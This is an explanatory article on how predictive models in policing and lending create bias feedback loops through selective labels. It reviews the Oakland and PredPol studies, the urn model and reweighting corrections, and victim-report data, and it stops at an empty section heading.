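# Breaking bias feedback loops with independent ground truth, randomised exploration and human review of training labels

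## How a model's decisions shape the data it learns from

A predictive model uses records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Organisations use such models to decide where police patrol, who gets credit, whom to interview for a job and which tax returns to audit, and they periodically retrain the models on newer records. But these decisions affect which records are created. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a police force records few drug offences on streets where it sends no officers. When the next version of the model is trained on those records, they can seem to confirm an earlier version's mistakes. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

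Much of the later work builds on *To predict and serve?*, in which Lum and Isaac (2016) studied how far police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, depart from actual offending, and how that difference affects patrol-planning software. Nobody has a full list of a city's crimes, so they estimated drug use from a synthetic population (invented residents whose make-up matches the census) and the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice* that they used the survey to estimate the chance that a person with a given demographic profile had used illegal drugs, then randomly marked each invented resident as a user or non-user according to that chance. They counted the users in each square of a grid to map estimated drug use without relying on police records.

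Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. Estimated drug use, by contrast, was spread across Oakland and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest American vendors of such software. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each square it computes a predicted crime rate

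λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime lifts the prediction by an amount that θ and ω set, and the lift fades at speed ω. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a shrewd remark about this borrowing: the method suits earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers are not everywhere.

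In the slides for *To Predict and Serve?* (Isaac and Lum, 2016), the algorithm used the previous six months of records to flag the squares with the highest predicted rates for each day of 2011. Patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

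The first run had no feedback loop because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. The algorithm passed on a bias that was already there. In a second run, Lum and Isaac raised the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap in predicted rates between targeted squares and the others grew well beyond the gap in the first run. The 20% is an assumption, so the run shows what follows if patrols find more crime where they go, but it doesn't measure how much more they really find.

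Critics raised two main objections. The first was that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may be a poor map of drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the loop in the second run would arise even from representative data. The second objection came from PredPol, which said it did not forecast drug crime at all. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's reason, that such crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods", which comes close to conceding the study's argument. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, adds that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among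 the company's predictions in emails to the San Francisco police. PredPol's objection still has some force, because police hear of burglary and car theft largely from victims, and the Oakland numbers do not carry over to those crimes.

The study also did not use any forecasts that a police force had received, as The Markup (2021) pointed out. The Markup later examined more than 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol had delivered to police, and found persistent race and income disparities between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not (*Investigations and Tools*, 2021). This confirms that the targeting was skewed, but does not establish that the skew grew.

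The evidence that feedback loops make bias grow still comes from simulations, and the most thorough recent example complicates the Oakland story. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, and detected crimes were added to the next day's data. The study compared PredPol with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers to wherever recorded crime is densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in officers' presence in five. The paper concludes that PredPol's bias nonetheless grew faster, although on one measure the short-memory version of hot spots policing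 changed fastest in most settings. In some settings the drift sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. Feedback loops can therefore arise without sophisticated software, and their direction depends on the city and its records. The "real" crimes in this simulation are themselves police records, so it can show drift away from those records but provides little evidence about bias already in them.

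### Labels and loops

A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as whether a past loan was repaid or defaulted. A *proxy label* stands in for what one wants to know, as when a police force counts arrests because it cannot count offences. *Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way. For example, an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them.

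The phrase "selective labels" comes from research on bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes the 2017 definition, in which the observed outcomes are "themselves a consequence of the existing choices" of the people deciding. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that defendant would have turned up for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists instances of the problem in medical testing, child welfare, credit, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

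A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a model's decisions shape the data used to train it or its successor. In policing, for example, patrols produce the crime records that direct later patrols. The cycle becomes a *runaway loop* if a small initial difference grows until the model's estimates no longer match the facts, as when almost all patrols end up in one of two districts with nearly equal crime. Selective labels do not create a loop by themselves; the bail judge's records are selective even if no model is involved. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) states that a loop through the training data can occur only if new records depend on the model's decision. If every case's outcome enters the data whatever the model decided, even frequent retraining does not create such a loop.

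### Four faults in the records

Discussions of "biased data" tend to treat four faults as one: some cases are never observed, the recorded label is wrong, the label measures the wrong thing, or the decision changes people's behaviour. Unobserved cases and changed behaviour can create biases that reinforce themselves. Wrong records and ill-chosen labels normally create fixed biases, which retraining repeats but does not enlarge. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction: measurement errors can arise in any prediction task, while selective labels and effects of the decision arise only where the decision influences the outcome.

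Most of the literature on feedback loops deals with problems caused by unobserved cases. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. Hiring algorithms get feedback only on the people an employer hired, and policing algorithms get data only on crime where officers patrol. The paper's urn model shows how much a tiny difference can then grow. Whether the error grows or merely persists depends on what the organisation records. A crime log of the kind modelled in the paper counts incidents but not patrols that found nothing, so a visit can raise a district's total but never lower it. A loan book records both repayments and defaults, so its errors, though still harmful, are more likely to persist than to grow.

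Wrong labels come from poor record-keeping or bad faith. *Predictive Policing* (Johnson, McKenzie and Wong) cites a newspaper investigation which found that Los Angeles police had misclassified 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes New York officers planting drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Training models on a wrong label does not create more wrong labels, unless the model's output leads police to produce false records, for example because officers sent to a flagged street feel pressure to make an arrest. A wrong label can still start a feedback loop, since a false arrest raises a street's predicted crime rate and may bring more patrols there, but the loop then grows because of the patrols.

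A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a health model that predicts the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's medical need. Collecting more data improves such a model's predictions of cost but does not make them a better measure of need. Choosing which offences to count has the same effect in policing. Richardson and colleagues gather survey estimates that white-collar crime has affected about 25% of households, compared with 7.37% for property crime and 1.06% for violent crime, yet patrol software concentrates on street, property and violent offences. That omission is large, but it does not grow with each retraining. Arrests are harder to classify because the gap between arrests and offences depends on where officers go. Oakland's drug records therefore combined a poor proxy with unobserved cases, and only the unobserved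 cases drove the loop.

Changed behaviour is the hardest of the four to see, because the records may be true. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that thinks an applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the borrower defaults, the lender records it correctly. People may also withdraw. Speech-recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, so some stop using them, and the training data tilt further towards native speakers. Isaac cites a study that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users leave an online platform if it recommends nothing they like, and newcomers resemble those who stay. The less-favoured group shrinks from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

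People's responses to a model's decisions can also counteract its predictions, and some feedback loops correct errors. If patrols deter crime, recorded crime falls where officers go, and so does predicted crime. Pagan and colleagues also simulate a system that at first underestimates one group's interest in a video. The underestimate fades because the system keeps updating its record of past clicks as people respond to recommendations.

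### Three rounds of lending

An invented example shows how an error can survive retraining indefinitely. In every round, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups 90% of applicants would repay, but the lender does not know this. It estimates each group's repayment rate from its own loan book and lends to a group only if the estimate is at least 80%.

The initial data covers 1,000 past loans to group A, of which 900 were repaid, and ten to group B, of which seven were repaid. Group B's result is ordinary bad luck, since with a true repayment rate of 90%, ten loans will yield seven or fewer repayments about 7% of the time. But its observed rate of 70% puts group B below the approval threshold.

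| | Group A: repaid / loans on record | Estimate for A | Group B: repaid / loans on record | Estimate for B | Good B applicants refused so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 / 1,000 | 90% | 7 / 10 | 70% | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1,800 / 2,000 | 90% | 7 / 10 | 70% | 900 |
| After round 2 | 2,700 / 3,000 | 90% | 7 / 10 | 70% | 1,800 |
| After round 3 | 3,600 / 4,000 | 90% | 7 / 10 | 70% | 2,700 |

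The lender retrains after every round, but its estimate for group B stays at 70% because refused applicants produce no repayment data. Meanwhile, the number of people wrongly refused climbs to 2,700. Group B's share of the loan book drops from about 1% to a quarter of 1%, so fitting the group well matters less and less to a model tuned for overall accuracy. An internal audit would find little wrong, because 90% of the new borrowers repaid, as the lender had predicted.

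If the lender had instead started with a 95% estimate for a group that actually repays 70% of the time, it would have made 1,000 loans, seen 300 defaults and corrected the estimate within one round. An estimate that is too low can go uncorrected because the lender makes no loans to the group and so collects no data on whether its members repay.

Suppose the lender accepts group B at a very high interest rate, under which only 75% can repay. After one round it has 1,000 new, accurate records, which show a repayment rate of about 75% for group B, still below the cutoff. The lender now observes every outcome, but the interest rate has changed those outcomes. More lending on the same terms will not reveal that 90% would have repaid at the ordinary rate.

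### Which remedy acts on which fault

Reweighting counts some records more heavily than others, which addresses cases the system observed too rarely but cannot help where no records exist. Exploration addresses cases the system would otherwise never observe, by deciding some of them against the prediction or independently of it to learn their outcomes. Independent ground truth is a measure of the real outcome whose recording does not depend on the system's past decisions. It can fill in unobserved cases and replace a label that measures the wrong thing. Label review, in which people re-examine the training labels, addresses wrong records; it could not have helped group B, whose ten labels were all correct. Monitoring outcomes by group over time repairs none of the four faults directly, but it is particularly useful against changed behaviour, which can leave every individual record accurate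 and show only in how a group fares from one round to the next.

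## Why small differences grow, and how reweighting the records corrects them

Ensign and colleagues model patrol planning with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a past crime recorded in district A, and each black ball for one recorded in district B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. Another ball of that colour goes into the urn only if the patrol finds a crime. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

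The model's assumptions favour the software. The officer discovers crime at the true rate in both districts and records it honestly, and nobody reacts to the patrols. The software succeeds if a district with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols.

### Equal and nearly equal crime rates

Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and the urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones. The officer goes to A on nine days in ten, so about nine in ten new balls are red, the same proportion as in the existing records. The estimate therefore has no tendency to move towards the true figure of one half.

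The long-run share of red balls then depends on chance and the starting records. The share settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls, a standard result that *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) includes in a broader theorem. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 90 red and 10 black, the final share will probably be within a few points of 90%. More patrols make the estimate steadier but not more accurate.

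If patrols instead find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, about 47.6% of the new balls are red, because A gets half the visits but slightly fewer finds per visit. Once A's share of the urn has fallen to 47.6%, A also gets fewer visits, and 45.2% of new balls are red. At every stage the odds of red to black among the new balls are ten elevenths of the odds in the urn, so A's share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1. The starting records don't change this outcome, even if A begins with a thousand and B with one.

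The theorem describes a limit, which can take a very long time to approach. In this urn, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11, so the ratio of red to black halves only when the number of black balls has grown about 2,000-fold. A police force that starts with 100 records from each district would need some 200,000 from B before A's share fell from a half to a third. If B had twice as much crime as A, a fourfold increase in B's records would be enough. Software that discards old records also drifts faster, because new records then make up more of its data. The 10% and 11% example shows that a small difference can grow without limit, but it is a poor guide to a real department's first few years.

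The runaway loop makes the residents of B bear all the police attention because of a one-point difference in crime, and if crime in A later doubled, no patrol would be there to discover it. The loop would do no harm if finding crime were the only aim, since an officer who always patrols B finds 11 crimes per 100 visits, while one who divides the visits in proportion to crime finds about 10.5.

### What victims' reports change

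Police also learn about crime from people who call them. Ensign and colleagues add these reported incidents to the urn, on the assumption that they arrive at the true crime rate wherever the officer happens to be. (Real victims report more readily in some places than in others, which the next section takes up.) Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents in each district, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. The weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1, set how much discovered and reported incidents count. The average number of balls added each day is then:

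| | Red balls added (A) | Black balls added (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | w_d d_A + w_r r_A | w_r r_B |
| Officer visits B | w_r r_A | w_d d_B + w_r r_B |

Because of the reports, both districts add to the records every day, even if one has no patrols. Without the reports, the top-right and bottom-left cells would be zero.

Renlund's theorem turns such a table into a long-run share. If x is the current share of red balls, its average direction of change has the sign of

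f(x) = Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r r_A,

where Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) is the weighted difference in discovered crime and R = w_r(r_A + r_B) is the total weight of reported crime. The share comes to rest where f(x) is zero and slopes downwards, so that a small disturbance dies away. That point is

x* = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A/Δ), with ν = ½ + R/(2Δ).

Here x* is the long-run share of red balls, and therefore of patrols sent to A. The formula applies only when B has more crime, which makes Δ positive. If A has more, one has to swap the labels first.

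The Oakland data supplies realistic numbers. In the two districts with the most drug records, estimated drug use came to 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier district is B, so r_B = d_B = 3.69 and r_A = d_A = 2.82. With equal weights, Δ = 0.435, R = 3.255 and ν ≈ 4.241, which gives x* ≈ 0.401. District B should get 56.7% of the patrols and gets 59.9%. The same calculation for other weights shows how much depends on the mix of records:

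| Weight of reported incidents | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | B's share of patrols, rates 2.82 and 3.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 59.9% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 52.4% | 56.7% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports weaken the loop without removing it. The table shows an excess for B in every row but the last. But equal weighting cuts that excess in the Oakland case from 43.3 percentage points to 3.2. With equal weights and accurate reports, it never goes above about 7.3 points, whatever the two crime rates are. The serious errors occur where nearly all records come from police discovery. Drug possession comes close to this because it has no victim to call the police.

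A separate experiment supports both halves of this account. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, distributed simulated crimes uniformly at random across a grid of 1,600 squares and ran PredPol's published algorithm on them. Police recorded a fixed baseline of about 30% of crimes in every square, and a larger fraction where the algorithm predicted more crime. Although no square was more dangerous than another, the squares separated into heavily and lightly recorded groups, and the feedback loop was visible by day 10. A chance cluster of early crimes was enough to start it. When the baseline was higher and patrols added less extra recording, the squares did not separate. Without any extra recording, the algorithm correctly treated the crime as random.

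Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even without biased data. Their last test suggests that how crime is recorded matters at least as much, since the same model behaved well once patrols stopped adding to the data. Their results were also inconclusive on crime data that imitated a real English area, where there were too few incidents per square for the algorithm to predict well.

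Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general result about why a source of information outside the loop helps so much. It concerns models that change the outcomes they predict, as when a platform expects people to watch a video for a long time and so displays it more prominently. Hardt writes the average outcome for a case x as αf*(x) + βh(x). The first term is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and h(x) is the current model's prediction. The numbers α and β set the strength of each. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions produces the next model,

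f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the first model's remaining influence by β/(1 + δ). If feedback is positive and δ is greater than β − 1, that influence shrinks towards zero and the predictions converge to a multiple of f*. They may all be too high or too low, but they rank the cases correctly, even when the stable signal is much weaker than the feedback.

This is encouraging, but two of its conditions are hard to meet in policing. The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every case. Suppose two districts have the same stable signal, but β is 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at two and five times the signal. A penalty of δ = 1 reduces the ratio between the predictions from 2.5 to 1.25, so they still differ. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data whichever model is in use.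 A police force that relies on discovered incidents breaks this condition whenever it stops patrolling a district.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

The urn goes wrong because discovered incidents build up in proportion to crime multiplied by patrols, when the estimate should follow crime alone. Ensign and colleagues propose a simple fix in which the officer, after discovering a crime, draws a second ball and adds the record only if that ball is the other colour. The officer therefore discards a discovered incident with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol was sent to that district.

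To see why this works, let p be the share of red balls in the urn, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol in A or B finds a crime. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball is p × λ_A × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black ball is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the ratio of these chances is λ_A to λ_B whatever the urn contains.

Take 1,000 days on which 90% of patrols go to A, with a 10% chance of finding crime in either district:

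| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of discarding each record | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9 |
| Records weighted instead of discarded | 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 | 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 |

The last row shows inverse probability weighting, which weights each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed. Horvitz and Thompson introduced this estimator in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. A district patrolled with probability p produces records on only a fraction p of days, and multiplying each record by 1/p makes up for the missing days. The weighted total of 100 is what the officer would have found, on average, by patrolling that district on all 1,000 days. Ensign and colleagues describe their rule as a version of this estimator that discards records instead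 of weighting them.

The practical advantage of discarding is that an analyst can filter the records before they reach the software, without changing the software. But it loses data. In the example, it throws away 82 of 100 discoveries, and with a 99 to 1 split between the districts it would throw away about 98 of 100. Weighting keeps every record, so it is the better choice if the software accepts weights.

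Weighting also works with more than two districts, but the second-ball rule does not. Its cancellation depends on the chance of not going to A being the same as the chance of going to B, as it is with two districts. If three districts have crime in the ratio 3:2:1 and the officer keeps a record whenever the second ball has a different colour, the quietest district gradually loses all its patrols, although it has a sixth of the crime. The analyst must instead keep each record with a probability proportional to 1/p, or weight it by 1/p. Ensign and colleagues expected their solution to extend to many districts, but warned of technical difficulties with the much smaller probabilities involved.

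Reported incidents don't need this correction, because they arrive whether or not the officer is there. Ensign and colleagues still adjust them, giving full weight to reports from the district the officer did not visit. The algebra suggests this step is unnecessary, because new balls already arrive in the right ratio if reports keep the same weight in both districts and the discard rule applies only to discoveries. Applying both changes literally would overcorrect slightly, giving the busier Oakland district about 55% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

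A police force that logs every patrol, including those that find nothing, can use an even simpler method and divide the crimes discovered in each district by the number of visits. This gives 10% for both districts in the example and wastes no data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, make fruitless patrols central to a model with any number of officers and districts. They assume that each officer can catch one crime a day, and aim to minimise the number of uncaught crimes. Police cannot observe that number, but they can count the officers who caught nothing, and the two always differ by the total amount of crime minus the number of officers.

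For instance, if three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes and the force sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers, two officers catch nothing and five crimes go uncaught. The difference of three equals the seven crimes minus the four officers. Because moving officers cannot change that difference, the deployment with the fewest idle officers also leaves the fewest crimes uncaught. The paper uses this to show that an algorithm can learn from discovered incidents alone, and that its average daily shortfall against the best fixed deployment shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is better if residents report all crime. With 100 officers, the term that depends on the number of officers falls from 10 to about 2.1.

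### Simulations with and without the correction

Ensign and colleagues tested the discard rule on the urn and on PredPol, using Lum and Isaac's Oakland data for both. In the urn simulation, the busiest district started with 609 balls, one for each past record. They paired it first with the second-busiest district, which had 379, and then with a randomly chosen district that had seven. Each day every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing, to imitate software that stops using old records. They ran each pairing 1,000 times, and each run lasted 1,000 days.

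| | Second-busiest district | Random district |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest district's share of starting records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Its correct share of patrols | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Outcome with discovered incidents only | Converges to 100% | Converges to 100% |
| Outcome with the discard rule | Close to the correct share | Close to the correct share |

The second pairing is the harder test because past records enormously exaggerated the difference between the districts, but the corrected urn still recovered. When reported incidents counted equally, the uncorrected urn settled nearer the right answer but still missed it, as the formula predicts. The correction again brought the urn close to the right answer.

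In the PredPol simulation, the software predicted a crime rate for each of two districts from the previous 180 days of incidents. The simulation then chose one district at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate, and repeated this for a year in each of 300 runs. Without correction, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not approach the true ratio, even with many reported incidents added. With the discard rule, they fluctuated noisily around the true ratio. Ensign and colleagues judge these results from plots and give no measure of the remaining error, so the simulations support the direction of the effect better than its size.

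Later work has added to these results but has not settled how the correction would perform in a real city. Vedege (2025), in *Feedback loops and bias in machine learning algorithms for predictive policing*, rebuilt PredPol with a discard rule and a penalty for uneven treatment of demographic groups. The new version was fairer and less prone to feedback loops, but less accurate at predicting crime. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected if it is measured against recorded crime, because software that keeps sending officers to the same streets is good at predicting the crime those officers record.

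Semsar and colleagues dispute the steady drift that the urn predicts. In their Baltimore simulation, the gap between neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime widened under PredPol in all eight settings. Under hot spots policing, it widened in six of the eight with a one-month memory, but in only three with a longer memory. The racial gap sometimes narrowed, in cases where one group's neighbourhoods started with more patrols and the drift favoured the other's. Semsar and colleagues suggest that a loop can weaken and then strengthen again as the pattern of newly recorded crime changes, which the urn cannot show because its crime rates are fixed. They did not test the discard rule, so how well it copes with shifting crime is still unknown.

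### Conditions for the correction to work

The correction recovers the rate at which patrols discover crime. It recovers the true crime rate only if officers everywhere are equally good at discovering crime and equally inclined to record it. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers record twice the share of the incidents they see in A as in B. The corrected urn will then settle at two thirds red. Reweighting stops the bias from growing but leaves the original bias in place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered and reported incidents do not reflect actual crime.

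The right weight also depends on the number of officers. In the Baltimore simulation, k officers in a neighbourhood detect a crime with probability 1 − 0.5^k, which is 75% for two officers and about 97% for five. The right weight is one divided by this probability. Dividing by the number of officers instead would overcorrect, because the fifth officer adds far less to the chance of detection than the first. Semsar and colleagues also point out that officers may be more vigilant in an area the software has flagged. The prediction would then affect what officers record after arriving, and knowing where the patrols went would not be enough to correct for this.

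Inverse probability weighting also requires positivity, which means that every kind of case has a known, non-zero chance of being observed. Very small chances meet this condition but can still cause problems. If patrols visit a district on one day in 100, each discovery there counts as 100, so a single lucky find can change the whole plan.

*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) reports a case in which reweighting failed badly. In its baseline scenario, one group had a 90% chance of selection and the other 1%. The largest weight was 681,289 times the smallest, although those two rates alone would give a ratio of 90. Even with perfect knowledge of how selection worked, the method was wrong by 6.1 percentage points, 758 times the error of stratification, which estimates each group separately and then combines the results. The study recommends abandoning the weights if the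 largest exceeds 100 times the median, if the weighted groups still differ clearly, or if the effective sample size falls below 50%. Its own effective sample size was 93.5%, so checking only that figure would not have revealed the problem.

Pooling data from several periods can make the weights less extreme. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper on decisions such as lending, calculates each weight from the combined probability of acceptance under all the policies used so far. The same method would help a police force that patrolled a district on half the days in one year and on 1% in the next. The average chance of a patrol over the two years is 25.5%, so every record gets a weight of about 4. Without pooling, records from the first year would get a weight of 2 and those from the second a weight of 100. Pooling only makes sense if crime in the district has stayed much the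 same. The paper's error bounds also require that anyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance earlier, so pooling cannot help with people who had no chance of acceptance under any earlier policy.

The correction fails if police always go to the places with the highest predictions. If A has ten records and B has nine, and the officer goes wherever the total is higher, the chance of a patrol in A is 1. The discard rule then throws away every discovery, and the totals stay at ten and nine. Weighting also fails, because A's records keep a weight of 1 and B has no new records to weight. If an analyst used the predicted shares, 53% and 47%, as if they were patrol probabilities, the discard rule would keep 47% of the discoveries in A and none would come from B, so A's lead would keep growing.

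Many patrol systems send officers to the highest-ranked places. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as doing this each day, but their simulation chose between districts by chance, which the correction requires. Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation flagged the top-ranked squares, and the policing example in *FairSense* (2025) gives extra officers to the 50 highest-ranked locations. Reported incidents or the fading of old records may eventually change such a ranking, but reweighting discovered incidents will not. To use the correction, a police force would first have to change its patrol plan so that lower-ranked places also had a known chance of a visit.

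## Independent ground truth: reports from victims, surveys and patients

Reweighting works only if police know how likely each place was to get a patrol. They avoid that problem if they train the model on records that come in wherever the patrols go. An analyst should ask three things about such a source:

- Does the recording of an outcome depend on where the system looked?
- Are some groups' outcomes more likely to enter the records than others'?
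- Does the record measure what the organisation wants to know?

Only dependence on where the system looked can create a loop. Unequal recording and an ill-chosen measure leave a fixed bias. Common sources of crime data do very differently on these questions:

| Source | Depends on where police patrol? | Unequal chance of recording? | Measures offending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Yes | Yes, in a direction that varies by offence | Only offences that police learn of and solve |
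| Victims' reports | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, if the crime has a victim |
| Victimisation surveys | No | Less so, though many households decline to take part | Yes, if the crime has a victim, but by where victims live |
| Police records of drug offences | Almost entirely | Yes | Only what officers happen to find |

Drug offences are the hardest to measure from victim reports, since neither buyer nor seller has a reason to call the police. Tax evasion also has no victim who reports it, which is one reason to audit some returns at random.

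### Arrest as a proxy for offence

American courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The scores estimate the chance that police will arrest a person again, because nobody has a record of every offence. Critics have long pointed out that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences. Researchers who check the scores for bias have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, which they regard as a more accurate record of the crimes people commit.

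They had three reasons for this view. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' accounts roughly matches that of those arrested. Several studies of crimes known to police found that Black violent offenders were less likely than white ones to be arrested. Officers also have less discretion over serious assault than over cannabis possession.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black.

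That pattern has at least two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or Black residents may cooperate less because of a history of heavy and discriminatory policing. Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with regression models, which adjust for the other circumstances of a crime. The strength and even the direction of the effect depended on which crimes they analysed, so they doubt that a simple model can settle the question.

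Arrest data can overstate minority offending for drugs and understate it for robbery, and no single correction factor will fix both. Arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence. A score trained on arrests will rate two equally dangerous people differently if one lives where police solve few crimes. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such a score may severely underestimate reoffending by sex offenders. Their data cannot be used to correct this, because it leaves out crimes that police never heard about.

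### The case for victims' reports

Companies that sell patrol software say that this criticism does not apply to them. PredPol has said that it uses no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, and Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said that its crime data came from victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out the companies' argument fairly before testing it. They argue that a burglary reported by the householder enters the records even if the police were patrolling another street.

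The companies add that patrols are meant to deter crime, so extra patrols need not produce extra arrests. A trial in Pittsburgh supports this. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in places where the software predicted a temporary flare-up and by 24% in long-standing hot spots, and officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols. With so few arrests, a feedback loop through arrest records would have had almost no new data. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that targeted patrols reduced crime.

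The most direct evidence on arrests comes from Los Angeles, where police tested PredPol's method in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The test targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day.

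Across the divisions as a whole, total arrests barely changed, and neither did the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
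| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's accuracy, because its boxes also contained about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly elsewhere.

This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It does not show that either was fair. Brantingham and colleagues say they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. There were also few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. That difference could be chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a real increase of ten points.

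The trial also could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated at random over the same months and any gradual distortion of the crime records would have affected both. The researchers may also have had a conflict of interest. Akpinar and colleagues describe them as affiliated with PredPol, and the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* notes that several of the researchers who wrote the 2015 paper on the same trial's crime results had a financial stake in the company.

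Still, the doubling of arrests inside the boxes is a strong argument for using victims' reports. Police made about 157 more arrests in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts'. If the software had learned from arrests, these extra ones would have raised its predictions for the streets where it had just sent officers. Brantingham and colleagues accept that reported crime may also produce a loop, but argue that it would draw police towards places where residents are asking for them.

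### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

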